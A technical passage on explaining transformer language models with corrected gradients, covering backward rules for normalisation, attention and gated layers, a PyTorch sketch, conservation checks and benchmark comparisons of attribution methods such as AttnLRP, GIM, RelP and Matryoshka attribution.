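Correcting for tanh should be simpler than correcting for LayerNorm. Each output entry depends on only one input entry, and tanh(0) is 0, so passing the relevance through unchanged gives exactly the effect of setting that input entry to zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline should also need fewer steps than with LayerNorm, unless αx is very large, because the output rises gradually.

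## Building an explanation method for a given architecture

The right correction for an operation depends on the question as well as on the architecture, so the question comes first. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. State the question that the scores should answer.
2. List every operation between the scored inputs or components and the output.
3. Choose a backward rule for each non-linear operation.
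4. Implement the rules by freezing and rescaling, without changing the forward pass.
5. Check conservation block by block.
6. Test faithfulness with an intervention that matches the question.

### Stating the question

Some users want to know which tokens supplied the content of an answer, given where the model attended. Freezing the attention weights shows this, but not why the model attended there.

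Others want to predict what would happen if they removed one part of the model or the input. Activation patching measures this directly when there are few candidates, and a gradient can pick out which ones to patch when there are many. In theory, this gradient should not be halved at products and, if the part is small, should include the ordinary gradient through normalisation. In practice, corrected gradients often predict the effects of single patches much better, as the results for RelP below show, so both estimates are worth comparing with a sample of measured effects.

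To divide the output among parts that act together, including those that direct attention, an explanation method needs to hold the normalisation divisors fixed, split credit equally between multiplied terms, and propagate the gradient through the softmax.

### Rules for a Llama-type block

Reading the model's forward code is a more reliable way to list its operations than printing its modules, because softmax, multiplication and activation functions often run as plain function calls, which do not appear in a list of modules.

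| Operation | Fault of the ordinary gradient | Options | Default, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, before each layer and before the logits | total relevance at each position falls to almost zero | freeze the divisor; leave as is | freeze: the best average results in all three ablation studies used it |
| Projections, position rotation, additions | none | – | leave as is: all are linear |
| Query × key | counts the scores' relevance twice | freeze the attention weights; halve; leave as is | halve, unless the weights are frozen |
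| Softmax | total depends on how scores and values vary together; redundant positions get no credit | freeze its output; leave as is (AttnLRP); soften (GIM) | freeze for questions about content; leave as is for questions about routing |
| Weight × value | counts the output's relevance twice | freeze the weights; halve | same choice as for the softmax |
| SiLU | adds a surplus, and can reverse the sign | freeze the sigmoid | freeze: it makes the total exact at no cost |
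| Gate × up | counts the output's relevance twice | halve; favour the gate; freeze the gate | halve: close to the best setting for tokens, and avoids the losses at the extremes |

Llama 3 shares each key and value among several query heads. This needs no rule, because copying a vector is linear.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed-routing version of these defaults for Llama 3. It freezes the RMSNorm divisor, the sigmoid and the attention weights, and halves the gradient at the feed-forward product.

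The choice between freezing the attention weights and using AttnLRP may depend on the model family. Arras and colleagues tested how well each method located the subject that a verb must agree with. AttnLRP did better on two Llama models, while freezing did better on two GPT-2 models, and they could not explain the difference.

### Code

This sketch leaves out the split into heads and the causal mask. `sdpa` stands for PyTorch's built-in attention function, which takes queries, keys and values and returns weighted averages of the values.

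```python
def half(t):                       # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * t + 0.5 * t.detach()

def rms_norm(h, gamma):
    r = (h.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
    return gamma * h / r.detach()

def attend(q, k, v):
    if routing_fixed:
        return sdpa(q.detach(), k.detach(), v)
    return half(sdpa(half(q), half(k), v))

def feed_forward(x, W):
    g, u = x @ W.gate, x @ W.up
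    return half(g * sigmoid(g).detach() * u) @ W.down

def block(h, W):
    x = rms_norm(h, W.gamma1)
    q, k, v = rotate(x @ W.q), rotate(x @ W.k), x @ W.v
    h = h + attend(q, k, v) @ W.o
    return h + feed_forward(rms_norm(h, W.gamma2), W)

h = embed(tokens).detach().requires_grad_()
streams = [h]
for W in weights:
    h = block(h, W)
    h.retain_grad()
    streams.append(h)

f = (rms_norm(h, gamma_final) @ W_out)[-1, target]
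f.backward()
scores = (streams[0] * streams[0].grad).sum(-1)      # one per token
totals = [(s * s.grad).sum() for s in streams]       # one per block boundary
```

Detaching the queries and keys makes the attention weights constant, even though `sdpa` never returns those weights. The other branch of `attend` reproduces AttnLRP. The outer `half` gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights, and the inner ones give half of what passes through the softmax to the queries and half to the keys. GIM changes the softmax's gradient, so it needs the softmax written out.

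None of these changes should affect the forward pass, so the first test is whether the logits match those of the original model.

Working with gradients is also faster than passing relevance back explicitly. Arras and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times over the original AttnLRP software, depending on the model and the graphics card.

### Checking conservation block by block

Llama's linear layers have no biases, so every entry of `totals` should equal f when `routing_fixed` is on. Any gap indicates a mistake in the code. Some loss is normal once relevance passes through the softmax, so this check is worth running first even for a method that will later include it.

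When the attributions at a layer don't add up to the logit, the size of the gap often helps identify the mistake. Suppose the logit is 12 and the output of one feed-forward layer accounts for 3 of it. The skip connection carries the other 9 past the layer, so a gap of 9 suggests that the sum left out the skip connection.

| Code for the feed-forward branch | Relevance the branch returns | Total below the layer |
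|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 12 |
| Divisor not frozen | 0 | 9 |
| Product not halved | 6 | 15 |
| Product halved twice | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Sigmoid not frozen, with every gate at g = 2 | 3.36 | 12.36 |

It makes sense to fix the normalisation layers first, because a branch with an unfrozen divisor returns zero whatever happened above the divisor, which hides every other mistake in that branch. If the divisor in the final normalisation layer before the logits is unfrozen, all the totals are zero.

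### Freezing everything: Golden's linear reconstruction

With enough of the model frozen, its whole output becomes a linear function of the input embeddings. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the entire SiLU gate in several families of language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The vector y that the model turns into its next token is then

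y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix of modified gradients. In Llama 3.2 3B, each Jᵢ has 3,072 rows and columns. The matrices explain the whole output vector instead of a single logit, at the cost of one backward pass for each of its entries.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden measured a reconstruction error whose standard deviation was about a millionth of the output's in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. A few directions dominated each matrix, some corresponding to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin" and others to possible next words such as "most".

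The matrices are valid only for the prompt that produced them, so they do not predict what the model would do with a slightly different one. The tiny error also doesn't show that they divide the credit correctly, because freezing the up branch and the sigmoid instead of the whole gate would reconstruct the output just as accurately from different matrices. Freezing the whole gate, as Golden does, was the worst setting in both of Jantsch and colleagues' faithfulness tests.

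### Operations that newer models add

Some of the rules below come from work on the component itself, while others are analogies with a similar operation.

| Component | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised queries and keys (Qwen3, Gemma 3) | freeze both divisors | analogy with RMSNorm |
| Normalisation after each layer (Gemma 2 and 3) | freeze the divisor | published: RelP on Gemma 2 |
| Capped logits (Gemma 2) | explain the logit before the cap | analogy with activation functions |
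| Sigmoid gate on the attention output (Qwen3-Next) | freeze the gate | analogy with LSTM gates |
| Mixture-of-experts router | freeze the router's weights, or treat them as AttnLRP does | AttnLRP published on Mixtral; freezing by analogy with attention |
| State-space layer (Mamba) | freeze the input-dependent parameters; halve at the gate | published: MambaLRP |

**Normalised queries and keys.** Qwen3 and Gemma 3 apply RMSNorm to each query and key before multiplying them. This makes no difference to the explanation if the attention weights are frozen, because no relevance then reaches the queries and keys. If relevance flows through the softmax, the relevance passed down through each query and key sums to almost zero unless the RMSNorm divisor is frozen. The softmax also changes the block totals, so they may not reveal this problem. The reliable check is to compare the totals just above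 and just below these norms. The closest published precedent is probably HiLRP, which freezes the vector lengths in CLIP's cosine similarity.

AttnLRP does run on such models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applied it to five models that take images as well as text, one of them built on Qwen3-8B, but did not test the treatment of the query and key norms separately.

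**Normalisation after each layer.** Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. Overlooking the divisor in either normalisation removes the whole branch's relevance, so the block total is the same for both mistakes. You can tell which divisor was overlooked from the total at the layer's own output. Gemma also multiplies by 1 + γ instead of γ, so copying `rms_norm` from the sketch above would change the logits.

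**Capped logits.** Gemma 2 passes each final logit z through 30 · tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. At z = 30 the capped logit is 22.8, but gradient × input recovers only 12.6. Explaining z instead avoids the problem, and the cap does not change the order of the logits.

**Gated attention.** Some recent models multiply the attention output by a sigmoid of another projection of the input. Because this gate is a sigmoid, the Taylor argument for LSTM gates works here, although it failed for SwiGLU, and the attention output should get all the credit. The drawback is that whatever opened the gate gets no credit.

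One could give the gate some credit by splitting the product's relevance equally between its two factors and using the ordinary gradient of the sigmoid. If the gate's input is z = 2, about 24% of the gate's half then reaches z. The rest acts like a bias, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 even when its input is zero. Passing the relevance through unchanged, as for SiLU, would be unsafe because the backward factor would be σ(z)/z, which is about 50 at z = 0.01 and −50 at z = −0.01.

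In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many feed-forward networks (the experts). The model runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, using weights from a softmax. This weighted sum has the same form as an attention head, so freezing the weights conserves relevance. AttnLRP's rules instead send half of the relevance to the router.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model either selects an expert or doesn't, so no gradient rule explains why the other experts did not run. If the model picks one expert and rescales its weight to 1, the router receives no gradient, even though it selected the expert. Measuring the router's influence requires forcing a different choice and rerunning the model.

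**State-space layers.** At each token, Mamba updates its running state s:

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜsₜ

The model computes A, B and C from its input. If A stays fixed while B and C grow in proportion to the input, doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. By Euler's theorem, the gradient × input attributions then sum to three times the output.

To build MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same procedure as this section, looking for the layers that break conservation and changing the rules there. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, which makes the recurrence linear. As with frozen attention weights, the explanation covers what information the state carried forward but not why that information was kept.

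### Rules per tensor operation: DynamicLRP

Most LRP software attaches rules to modules such as attention or LayerNorm, so each new kind of module needs new code. The software for AttnLRP, for example, keeps a modified copy of every architecture it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP applies these rules to the graph of operations that PyTorch records for the backward pass, without modifying the model.

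The main difficulty is that PyTorch stores only what it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of c = a + b does not depend on a or b, so PyTorch discards both, but a rule that divides relevance between them according to their sizes needs their values. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the postponed step and every step that depended on it.

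Skip connections can make two such searches wait for each other. In that case, the program runs a search ahead of the normal order. The running time stays proportional to that of a backward pass, but the placeholders use extra memory.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Whisper and Mamba, but no mixture-of-experts models. The rules covered 99.92% of the recorded operations. (The paper reports 31,465 operations in total, but its per-model counts add up to 30,865. The percentage is the same either way.) Of the 25 uncovered operations, 24 were a variant of "split" in Mamba.

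The DynamicLRP paper tested faithfulness on only four of the models. On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP, ran about 60% faster and used about 70% more memory. But it had been set to imitate AttnLRP's rules for linear and convolutional layers and to skip the softmax, so the tie mostly shows that it can reproduce existing rules.

A program can have a rule for every operation and still apply one that doesn't suit the place where the operation occurs. Multiplication appears in RMSNorm, in SiLU and between the two SwiGLU branches, and the defaults above treat each case differently. If a program instead split every product equally, it would also split the one between a vector and the reciprocal of its root mean square. For the input (3, 4), half of the first output's 0.849 would then go to the divisor. If the program shared that half in proportion to the squared entries, the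 second input would get a score of about +0.27, although removing that input would raise the output by 0.566. A system based on operations therefore still has to recognise normalisations.

The addition rule that Lee and Millan Arias describe also differs from gradient × input because it divides relevance in proportion to absolute values. If a = 5 and b = −3, the sum is 2. Gradient × input assigns 5 to a and −3 to b, while the absolute-value rule assigns them 1.25 and 0.75, so b gets positive relevance even though it lowers the output. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even if both add up to the logit.

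### RelP: corrected gradients in attribution patching

In circuit analysis, the same rules go into the attribution patching formula. *RelP* keeps the difference between the two prompts' activations but replaces the ordinary gradient with a corrected one, ρ:

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

The paper compared both versions with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. These are some of the correlations with the measured effects:

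| Model | Residual stream: ordinary | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: ordinary | Attention outputs: RelP | Feed-forward outputs: ordinary | Feed-forward outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

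Over all eight models, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where both methods were already accurate. Even the corrected estimates are only moderately accurate for Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model. The paper does not explain why, but one possible cause is that it applied no correction to attention in any model.

RelP froze the LayerNorm divisors in the original GPT-2 Small, and the correlation for the residual stream rose from 0.75 to 0.97. This is surprising because Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from the same model did not make attribution patching more accurate. The contrast suggests that their result depended partly on how the model adapted to losing LayerNorm. But RelP also corrected GELU, and errors of scale affected Baroni and colleagues' measure but not the correlation, so the two results do not strictly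 conflict.

The name RelP refers to more than one set of rules. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time and adopted the name, but their version freezes the attention weights. A report of results should therefore list the rule used for each operation instead of only naming the method.

Arora and colleagues scored individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Their method found more accurate circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

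They also used freezing to separate two kinds of connection between neurons. The ordinary connection from one neuron to a later one includes effects that pass through neurons in between. Stopping the gradient at the intermediate feed-forward layers leaves only the direct effect. Circuits built from direct effects were more faithful, keeping over 80% of the model's preference with a tenth of the candidate connections.

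### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a rule for the feed-forward layers by training a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. Most of its units (features) are inactive on any given prompt, and they often correspond to a recognisable concept. The method then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, and stops the gradient at the original feed-forward outputs.

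With all of this fixed, each feature affects later ones linearly. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ. The connections into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, so conservation holds at every feature. Extra nodes hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

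Because the graphs treat attention weights as frozen, they leave out how a word affects where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt containing the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by "(N", which the model completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

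Exact sums do not validate the graph either. With the extra nodes, the substitute reproduces every activation on the prompt, but it could do so by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features and checked whether the model responded as the graph predicted. It usually did, with some deviations.

Different attribution methods can find different circuits for the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) built circuits for six tasks in five language models, using RelP and a form of integrated gradients. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of attention heads and feed-forward layers had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. This was lower than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. A circuit that appears under only one attribution method needs further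 testing before anyone relies on it.

### Common faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed forward pass | logits differ from the original model's | compare logits before computing any scores |
| Missed normalisation layer | total falls to zero, or by one branch's relevance | stop the program if any normalisation runs unmodified |
| Fused kernel | scores match ordinary gradient × input | switch the kernel off, or detach its inputs |
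| Cached keys and values | only the newest token gets a score | run the whole prompt without the cache |
| Unassigned biases | a gap remains although every rule is right | set the biases to zero for the check |
| Near-zero denominator | a few enormous scores, or "not a number" | use the gradient form, which has no division |
| Low precision | small gaps with no pattern across layers | repeat the check in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic |

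Fused kernels combine several operations into one piece of optimised code. A replacement softmax or SiLU can be correct and still have no effect, because the kernel never calls it. For attention, the calls to `detach()` and `half()` in the sketch avoid this problem by changing only what enters and leaves the kernel. This does not work for a fused RMSNorm or SwiGLU, because the divisor and the sigmoid exist only inside the kernel.

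Setting the biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest, lets you test the code but also changes the model. The final explanation should therefore use the original biases and include how much of the output they account for. Qwen2, for instance, has biases in its query, key and value projections, so its attributions will not sum exactly to the logit even if the code is correct.

Near-zero denominators cause trouble mainly in code that divides explicitly. The example in LXT's documentation adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the input of SiLU before dividing by it. In float16, 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero, so an input of exactly zero gives 0/0. Computing the sigmoid directly avoids the division. The conservation check has a similar problem when the explained logit is close to zero, because even a tiny gap is then a large percentage of the logit. The absolute gap is more informative in that case.

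Freezing can also cause errors in programs that optimise the relevance scores. Allouche and Keshet adjust a model's keys and values while it generates text, so that more relevance goes to the image or the audio. This requires the derivative of the relevance. After a call to `detach()`, PyTorch treats the frozen factor as a constant in that derivative too. The relevance of a SiLU input x is x · σ(x), whose derivative is σ(x) + x · σ′(x), but the program would return only σ(x).

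Low precision degrades the check more than it degrades the scores. Arras and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on how well their methods located the subject of a verb. Judging roughly from Golden's errors, a gap of one part in a thousand in the check is normal in float16, but in 32-bit arithmetic it probably means the code has a mistake.

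## Judging whether a corrected explanation is better

A program can pass every conservation check and still rank the wrong tokens first. Researchers therefore judge whether a correction improves explanations by comparing whole methods on faithfulness tests. Corrected methods usually beat ordinary gradients by a wide margin, but how they rank against each other changes from test to test, partly because the tests measure different things.

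### LibraGrad on seven vision transformers

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on seven vision transformers using ImageNet images. The table gives averages across the models. Higher is better for deletion and segmentation, and lower is better for the completeness error.

| Method | Deletion | Segmentation | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25.4 | 38.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 39.9 | 8.3 |
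| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | 43.3 | 6.2 |
| CP-LRP | 39.8 | 45.5 | 216.1 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 50.4 | 13.6 |
| Gradient × input with LibraGrad | 45.1 | 54.8 | – |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 | – |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.2 | 67.9 | – |

LibraGrad improved gradient × input on all seven models in both tests. The gain in deletion accuracy ranged from 6.6 points on ViT-L to 31.8 on EVA2-S, the model with SwiGLU layers.

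LibraGrad and AttnLRP have nearly the same deletion score, 45.1 and 44.9, when only the attribution scores for the input are used. LibraGrad's best deletion score, 64.2, comes from combining it with FullGrad+, which also adds up the attribution scores from every layer. This summing raised the deletion score from 30.7 to 40.6 even without any correction. The comparison does not include a version of AttnLRP summed over the layers, so it is unclear how much of LibraGrad's larger lead comes from its backward rules.

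Mehri and colleagues call LibraGrad's improvement universal, which is nearly right. However, it made gradient × input worse on MURA, a set of medical X-rays, where the deletion score fell from 25.5 to 21.6. It also slightly worsened TokenTM, a method that combines gradients with attention weights, on one of the six models where they tested it.

### A large completeness error can accompany a better ranking

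CP-LRP had a larger completeness error than gradient × input on all seven models, yet it had the better deletion score on six of them. Most of its average error of 216 comes from EVA2-S, where it was 1,233, compared with 8.9 for gradient × input. Without that model, the average would be about 47. Even on EVA2-S, CP-LRP had a much better deletion score than gradient × input, at 48.0 against 32.3.

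The completeness error is a poor guide to how well a method ranks the patches. If the logit is 9, a method that gives every patch a score of zero has an error of only 9, although it explains nothing. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the total badly wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged.

CP-LRP's error on EVA2-S may be largely of this second kind. The method freezes LayerNorm but does not halve the gradient at the SwiGLU product, and ten such products in a row would multiply the relevance by 1,024. AttnLRP does halve the gradient, and its error on the same model was only 2.2. The missing halving cannot explain every large error, because AttnLRP's error reached 38 on BEiT2-L.

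FullGrad with LibraGrad had a completeness error of zero, as the theory predicts. The version that did best at deletion, FullGrad+, counts the output again at every layer, so its scores add up to several times the output. Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error on only 100 images and treat it as a sanity check, which seems appropriate.

### GIM, AttnLRP and LTP on language models

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods for scoring input tokens. The table averages their published results over six datasets and the five Llama and Qwen models on which they ran every method.

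| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP score similarly, and both score far better than the other two methods. GIM scored better than AttnLRP on sufficiency in 21 of the 30 model-dataset combinations and worse in 5. On comprehensiveness it scored better in 17 and worse in 9, and many of these differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations. Most of the gain over ordinary gradients therefore seems to come from the two features they share, a fixed divisor in the normalisation layers and an equal split at products.

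The performance of integrated gradients can depend heavily on the model. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, their comprehensiveness was almost zero on five of the six datasets, but on Gemma-2 2B they slightly beat GIM on three datasets. The averages exclude Gemma-2 2B because AttnLRP had no implementation for it.

Edin and colleagues tuned GIM's temperature on two of the six datasets, FEVER and HateXplain. GIM's lead over AttnLRP is no larger on those two than on the other four, so the tuning does not seem to have inflated this comparison.

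Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1 8B using factual prompts (Known 1000), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). The scores are again recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
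| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention weights, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP led on all three. Its lead was largest on the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, and small on SQuAD, where averaging the attention weights did almost as well. The experiment included neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP. Since LTP's default rules are almost the same as AttnLRP's, the results are good evidence for corrected gradients in general but not for choosing LTP over AttnLRP.

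### Sentences and pictures with a known answer

Another way to judge an explanation is to use a task where people know which part of the input should matter. Arras and colleagues used subject–verb agreement. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

They collected about 29,000 examples from natural text and used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find each verb's subject. They kept only the examples where the model chose the right verb form, and explained the difference between the logits of the two forms. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

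| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

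ALTI-Logit freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, and does not trace credit back through the feed-forward layers. It was the best method on GPT-2 but did much worse than AttnLRP on Llama. Gradient × input was close to random on GPT-2. The size of the gradient alone matched AttnLRP on BERT but was barely better than random on Llama.

One of the four metrics in the study reverses the ranking. Under this metric, every subject token should have a positive score and every other token a score of zero or below. Gradient × input got 0.50 to 0.61, AttnLRP got 0.33 to 0.41, and random token scores get 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption is wrong. Other words can reasonably support the right verb form too, so a positive score outside the subject is not necessarily an error.

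Mistakes in the labels can matter as much as the choice of metric. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81. The reciprocal rank is 1 if a subject token comes first, ½ if the highest-ranked one comes second, and so on. The parser also makes some mistakes, though these probably affect all methods similarly.

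A more basic limitation is that the labels identify the word that should determine the answer, which may not be the word the model used. If a model predicted "are" because of another plural noun nearby, a faithful explanation would highlight that noun and receive a lower score.

Segmentation scores have the same weakness. A model might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful explanation would then highlight some water. In the LibraGrad experiments, correcting GradCAM+ on DeiT3-H raised deletion accuracy from 44.5 to 48.7 but lowered the segmentation score from 60.3 to 46.7. The deletion result deserves more weight if the aim is to learn what the model relied on.

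### Two circuit metrics give different verdicts on GIM

Edin and colleagues used GIM's gradients in edge attribution patching on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They compared this with ordinary attribution patching and a variant that uses integrated gradients, averaging the results over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
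|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Best variant with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than the integrated-gradients variant in all 11 combinations. The two tied on CMD, and even ordinary attribution patching was almost as good.

CPR and CMD disagree about circuits that outperform the model. Suppose three components contribute 3, 3 and −2 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the two helpful components has a logit difference of 6, or 1.5 times the model's. CPR counts the extra 0.5 as a gain, while CMD counts it as an error of 0.5, the same as for a circuit that reproduces only half of the model's logit difference.

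The benchmark also ranks edges differently for each metric. CPR uses signed scores, so harmful edges come last, whereas CMD uses absolute values. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They object that CMD penalises a method for correctly giving a harmful edge a large negative score, because that edge is then added early. The objection is fair, but a circuit with twice the model's logit difference does not describe the model accurately either, so a high CPR mainly shows that a method can find the components that favour the right answer.

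Measuring each edge's effect exactly does not guarantee a better circuit. In the three combinations with results for exact activation patching of edges, that method's CPR was 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM's was 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. Edges interact, so the set with the largest individual effects is not always the best set to keep.

GIM's advantage also depends on the layer. When Edin and colleagues tested each layer separately, GIM was clearly the best method in the early layers, but integrated gradients were slightly better in the middle and late ones.

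### Learned masks beat the corrected gradients

*Matryoshka attribution*, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the ranking instead of deriving it from backward rules. Every component starts with a score of zero, and training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
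3. Run the model with each activation blended with the one from a second prompt. A mask value near 1 keeps the original activation, and a value near 0 replaces it.
4. Adjust the scores so that the masked model favours the right answer more strongly.

Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient in this training is a form of gradient × input, computed on the masked model. Averaging the first update over the random choices gives a form of integrated gradients. Training therefore starts close to ordinary attribution and then improves on it.

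On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it is not directly comparable. Arora and colleagues also tuned and reran competing methods on the public test set, where Matryoshka attribution significantly outperformed all of them, including AttnLRP, GIM and integrated gradients.

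This is strong evidence that gradient corrections leave room for improvement, but the size of the lead should be interpreted with some care. The training maximises the same logit difference that CPR measures, using the same kind of replacement. A CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits had, on average, more than five times the full model's logit difference, so many of them must behave quite differently from the model.

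Arora and colleagues themselves point out this flaw in CPR and another one. CPR averages over the share of edges kept, so circuits with more than half of the edges take up half of the range, and circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges hardly count. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the score has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

They therefore propose a second metric, compactness, which measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients on compactness for some types of component and came close for others. When they made small values of k more common in training, it overtook integrated gradients, though its CPR fell somewhat. Its huge lead on CPR thus shrinks considerably on compactness, which exaggerated logit differences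 don't inflate.

The learned ranking also describes a whole dataset of prompts, so corrected gradients are better for explaining the output on an individual prompt. A new task does not always require new training, because a ranking learned on one task sometimes works well on a related one, as with subtraction and addition.

The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. AttnLRP's ranking was close to Matryoshka attribution's. This would be expected if the activation functions and products in feed-forward layers cause much of the error, although the experiment did not isolate them.

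### What removal tests can miss

Deletion tests rely on the assumption that removing a token takes away its information and changes nothing else. But a text with half of its embeddings set to zero is unlike the model's training data, and the output may change simply because the input is strange. A method could then score well by selecting tokens whose removal disrupts the model. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that setting parts of the input to zero may cause such artefacts.

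The problem is easier to see with internal components. On the IOI prompts, Jantsch and colleagues included a method that ranks attention heads by activation size and ignores the answer. It scored 92.9, ahead of LTP at 86.9 and attribution patching at 84.4. But LTP found a much smaller effective circuit, which raised the right answer's probability to over 140% of the original with around 0.001% of the components. The probability fell again as opposing components were added back. As with GPT-2 Large, the area under the curve doesn't reflect this advantage.

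They therefore also compared LTP's scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads with a noticeable effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. Reporting only one of these figures could make the method look excellent or poor, depending on which one was chosen.

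Redundancy is another limitation of patching one component at a time. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied it in small transformers with four layers and 20 components, which learned to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and were tested on longer lists. Ye ranked the components first by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, then by the drop in accuracy when a component's output was replaced with its average.

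The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one of the ten sorting models. In the sorting models, most of the heads that the gradient ranked too high were in the second of the four layers, and most of those it ranked too low were in the last.

Removing the apparently overrated components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. The sorting models had about 3.5 overrated heads each. If the joint test removed all of these and nothing else, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would still be four times as large.

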